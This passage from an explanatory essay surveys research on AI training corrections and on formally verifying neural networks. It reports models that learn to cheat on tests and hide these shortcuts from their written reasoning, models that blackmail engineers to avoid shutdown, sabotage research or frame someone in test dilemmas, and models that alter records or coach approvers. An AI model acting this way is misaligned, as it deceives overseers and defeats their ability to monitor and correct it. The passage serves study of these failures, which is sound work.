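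Two papers suggest that emergent misalignment is less robust than these results imply. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depends on seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few good examples appeared to realign a model almost at once, as in OpenAI's experiment, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models trained in settings where they learned to cheat showed severe misalignment in some tests, but not consistently across all of them.

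Fragile effects are hardly better than robust ones for a developer correcting a model. If the length of the examples can determine whether a repair works, the developer can't predict the repair's effect by reading the examples.

### Shortcuts the model stopped mentioning

A correction can also make a check useless. During training, models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task, such as writing code that detects the tests and prints the expected results. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the shortcut often appears in that text, where developers can look for it.

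*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in that reasoning over the course of training, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Anyone who monitored only those words would have thought the penalty was working.

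In the solutions themselves, however, characteristics associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a similar run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. It was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, but the comparison makes the penalty the likely cause.

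A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and gradient descent can produce either change, whichever one the developers intended. A programmer could similarly hide an error by deleting the line that logs it. A reviewer reading the code change would see that at once, whereas Google's researchers had to compare the model's reasoning with its solutions to find out which change training had made.

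### Training on the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes another check that nearly misled the people using it. Anthropic had tested its models in three fictional dilemmas. In the first, a model finds out that engineers intend to shut it down and has the means to blackmail one of them. In the second it has a chance to sabotage research, and in the third to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases on average.

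The obvious remedy was to train the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well. The researchers compared several versions:

| Extra training | Tokens of training text | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the AI doesn't misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
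| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two versions did equally well on these tests, but Anthropic also ran automated audits that covered many other situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits. The model trained to give advice did best in them, even though its training was less like the tests, since the user had the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it.

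The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it removes a warning sign while leaving most of the problem in place.

The researchers think the advice worked because it taught the model reasons as well as correct behaviour. The quality of the reasons mattered too. The rate of misbehaviour was 1 per cent when, as a final step in preparing the advice, an AI rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, and 19 per cent without that step. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also helped. In one experiment it cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though none of these texts resembled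 the tests.

A correction can spread too little as well as too much. Training on insecure code changed the model's answers to questions about philosophy and marriage, while training on thousands of well-handled dilemmas barely affected other kinds of misbehaviour. In both cases, researchers found out how far the training reached only by testing the model on situations unlike those in the training. They are still looking for such situations. A later post from Anthropic acknowledges the progress on blackmail and describes models from several developers that altered records, hid a code change or coached the person who was supposed to give approval.

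### What people can prove about a network

A proof could replace this search, and researchers have proved useful statements about some networks. The simplest method, bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with a range and calculates the largest and smallest values that range could produce.

The shop's email network, with its three subjects in two neurons, is small enough to do by hand. Suppose the inputs can now be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how much of the email concerns each subject. The shop wants to prove that an email almost entirely about a late parcel always gets the right label. It takes a late-parcel input between 0.9 and 1, and gift-card and job-application inputs between 0 and 0.1:

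```
neuron 1 = late parcel + job application       0.9 to 1.1
neuron 2 = gift card + job application         0 to 0.2

"late parcel"     = neuron 1 - neuron 2        0.7 to 1.1
"gift card"       = neuron 2 - neuron 1        always negative, so 0
"job application" = neuron 1 + neuron 2 - 1    0 to 0.3
```

"Late parcel" scores at least 0.7 and the other two labels score at most 0.3, so a few sums are enough to prove that "late parcel" scores highest for every one of infinitely many emails.

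The range for "late parcel" is wider than it needs to be. Its true minimum is 0.8, because any job-application input raises both neurons equally and cancels out when the network subtracts one from the other. The computed range doesn't reflect this cancellation because the method handles each neuron's range separately. In a deep network, the excess width grows at every layer until the ranges are too wide to prove anything.

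Better verifiers keep track of how neurons depend on one another and split difficult problems into cases, such as one where a certain neuron is active and one where it is not. The number of cases can double with each neuron. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete for a common type of network, which means that no known method solves every instance quickly. Their own verifier still proved useful facts about networks of 300 neurons each, built for an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. For example, it proved that the system would not advise a turn when the other aircraft was far enough away.

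α,β-CROWN, one of the strongest later verifiers, can handle some image-recognition networks with millions of weights. It usually proves something more modest, that no slight change to the pixels of a particular picture will change the network's answer. Each proof covers only that picture and slight variations of it.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and colleagues, tries to use an understanding of a network to prove how accurate it is overall. They studied small transformers that had to pick the largest number in a short list. Running a network on every possible list would prove its accuracy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. A proof based on an explanation of how the network finds the largest number can be shorter, because it can cover many lists at once.

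Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of building such proofs. Shorter proofs tended to guarantee a lower accuracy, but a more faithful explanation of the network improved the guarantee. The main obstacle was many small errors with no apparent pattern. Each was harmless, but a proof has to allow for them all adding up in the worst way.

Proofs about networks are in one respect easier to update than proofs about code. People had to repair seL4's proof themselves after a change to the code, whereas a network verifier can run again on the corrected weights without human help. Gross and colleagues could apply their methods to 151 separately trained networks. But the verifier has to redo the whole proof even after a tiny correction, since every weight may have changed.

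These results concern networks at least thousands of times smaller than a large language model. Correct behavior is also harder to specify for a language model. People can write "the drone does not turn when the other aircraft is far away" as a condition on a few numbers, but nobody knows how to write "the model does not flatter the user" as a condition on all possible conversations.

Boiten sees a role for networks inside larger systems that can reliably detect and manage the networks' mistakes. Ordinary code can detect them if correct answers are easier to recognise than to produce. A network that searches for mathematical proofs can be wrong most of the time without doing harm, because a small program that people understand checks every step. In the delivery charge example, the checking program would have to work out the correct fee itself, so the shop would not need the network.
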